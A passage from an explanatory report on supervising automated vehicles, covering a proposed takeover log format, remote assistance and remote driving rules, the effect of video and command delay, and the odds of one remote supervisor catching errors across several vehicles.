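The UK government already recommends recording the vehicle's software version, position, speed, steering and braking at least ten times a second, along with the time of any intervention. The log below uses invented entries to show a proposed format that also records what the operator expected. None of these organisations prescribes this format.

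| Entry | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Place, time and software version | Roadworks sign, northbound, 8:42am, version 12 | Data recorder |
| Vehicle's behaviour at takeover | Steady speed 20 metres before the sign | Data recorder |
| Expected error | Harsh braking | Operator |
| Reason for expecting it | Braked hard here on Tuesday | Operator |
| Purpose of the takeover | Comfort, two passengers standing | Operator |
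| Replay result | Gentle braking, no jolt | Engineers |

Operators should not have to type any of this while supervising. A second crew member could enter it, or the operator could record a short voice note at the next stop, much as Porsche's commuters did after their interventions. Where operators already expect trouble, it would be better to write down the expected error before the trip. Otherwise an operator who grabbed the wheel in alarm may sincerely misremember the takeover as planned.

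The replay results could partly make up for the clean passes lost when operators override. Suppose the log contains ten early takeovers at the sign, and the simulated bus brakes harshly in only one. The earlier formula then gives an estimated error rate of (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 17%, just below the 20% threshold. The team could then agree to cover the brake at the sign instead of taking over, and see whether the real bus behaves as it did in the simulation.

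Replay results would be a bad way to grade operators. If a vehicle makes a dangerous error on one pass in a hundred, an operator who correctly takes over every time will have about 99 replays that show no error for each one that does. A manager who looked only at the percentages would conclude that 99% of these takeovers were unnecessary. Those passes might have been safe without a takeover, but the operator was still right to take over each time.

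### Remote guidance and remote driving

Much of this guidance no longer applies once the supervisor is outside the vehicle. PAS 1884 covers operators outside the vehicle only if they can see it directly. J3018 and the consortium's guidance are for people on board. So is BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials. Specification* (2026), which sets requirements for the safety case.

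The California DMV distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The state requires a permit for remote drivers, and their employers must describe how they assess and reduce the risk of fatigue. It dropped a proposed permit for assistants because they do not drive.

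In early 2026 Senator Ed Markey received letters from seven robotaxi companies about their remote staff. According to Futurism, citing Wired, Waymo's staff help a stuck car by making higher-level decisions about where it should go next, but do not drive it. Tesla's remote operators, by contrast, can take direct control at up to 10 mph after all other interventions have failed. Tesla told Markey that this lets it promptly move a vehicle out of a "compromising position". It refused to disclose how often this happens, calling the figure a trade secret.

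Neither arrangement, as Futurism describes it, is designed for early takeovers. Waymo's staff help when a car is stuck, so they would not normally be watching one that is about to make a mistake it has not detected. Tesla's operators take control only after other measures have failed. A speed of 10 mph is enough to move a car out of a junction but not to take over from one travelling at 40 mph.

These arrangements therefore differ from the safety operator's job done remotely. A person must watch continuously to anticipate errors from a distance, and the UK government requires this in remote-controlled trials. It also expects such a trial to be as safe as one with a driver on board. In California, both assistants and remote drivers must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. An assistant who happened to see an error coming could stop the vehicle early, but stopping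 in a live traffic lane can create a new hazard.

### Delay and a restricted view

With remote supervision, video takes time to reach the operator, and commands take time to reach the vehicle. If the video takes 0.2 seconds and the command takes 0.1 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels another 3 metres during the delay. In the earlier example of the bus and the stopped van, this delay reduces the time available to the operator from 2.75 to 2.45 seconds. In the 40 mph example, it takes up more than a quarter of the operator's 1.1 seconds.

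An average delay can hide occasional long ones. If the connection stalls for 1.5 seconds, the vehicle covers 15 metres at the same speed before it responds, and the operator may not realise that the picture has frozen. The California DMV requires companies that test or operate without a driver to disclose the average and maximum delay between vehicle and remote assistant, and to describe how they tested whether their operations can cope with these delays.

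Delay makes anticipation more valuable. An operator who acts 3 seconds before an expected error still has 2.7 seconds left after a delay of 0.3 seconds, whereas one who waits for the error may have run out of time. But working remotely can make anticipation harder. Operators on board can feel the vehicle start to brake and hear a cyclist shout, while remote operators watching a screen may have neither cue. According to Futurism's report, incomplete awareness of the surroundings and delay are both risks of remote driving.

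A remote view could be better in some respects. A screen that shows the rear cameras next to the road ahead might help operators check behind the vehicle, which the Linköping operators often failed to do. Researchers could test this by measuring where remote operators look, using the same method as on the shuttles.

### Several vehicles per person

Remote supervision saves much more on staff if one person can watch several vehicles, but this sharply reduces the chance of catching an error. Suppose a supervisor watches four vehicles in turn for 3 seconds each, in a 12-second cycle. One vehicle fails to slow for a van, leaving 2.75 seconds to prevent a collision, and the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to respond. They can prevent the collision only if they are already watching that vehicle or turn to it within 1.25 seconds. If the error starts at a random moment, the chance of this is (3 + 1.25)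 ÷ 12, or about 35%. An added delay of 0.3 seconds reduces it to 33%, so in this example dividing attention lowers the chance far more than the delay does.

Knowledge of the route could help a supervisor choose which vehicle to watch. If the supervisor knows that a bus has trouble at a certain junction, they can bring it to the main screen as it approaches. This works as long as two vehicles do not need attention at once. If each vehicle independently spends 10% of its time near a known trouble spot, then when one of four vehicles is near a trouble spot, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of the other three is too. With ten vehicles, the chance is 61%.

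California requires companies to explain how they assign requests for help and how they decide the number of remote assistants who must be available. When vehicles ask for help, the main concern is how long each has to wait. But a vehicle that fails silently sends no request, so a company could answer every request within seconds and still have nobody watching when an early takeover was needed.
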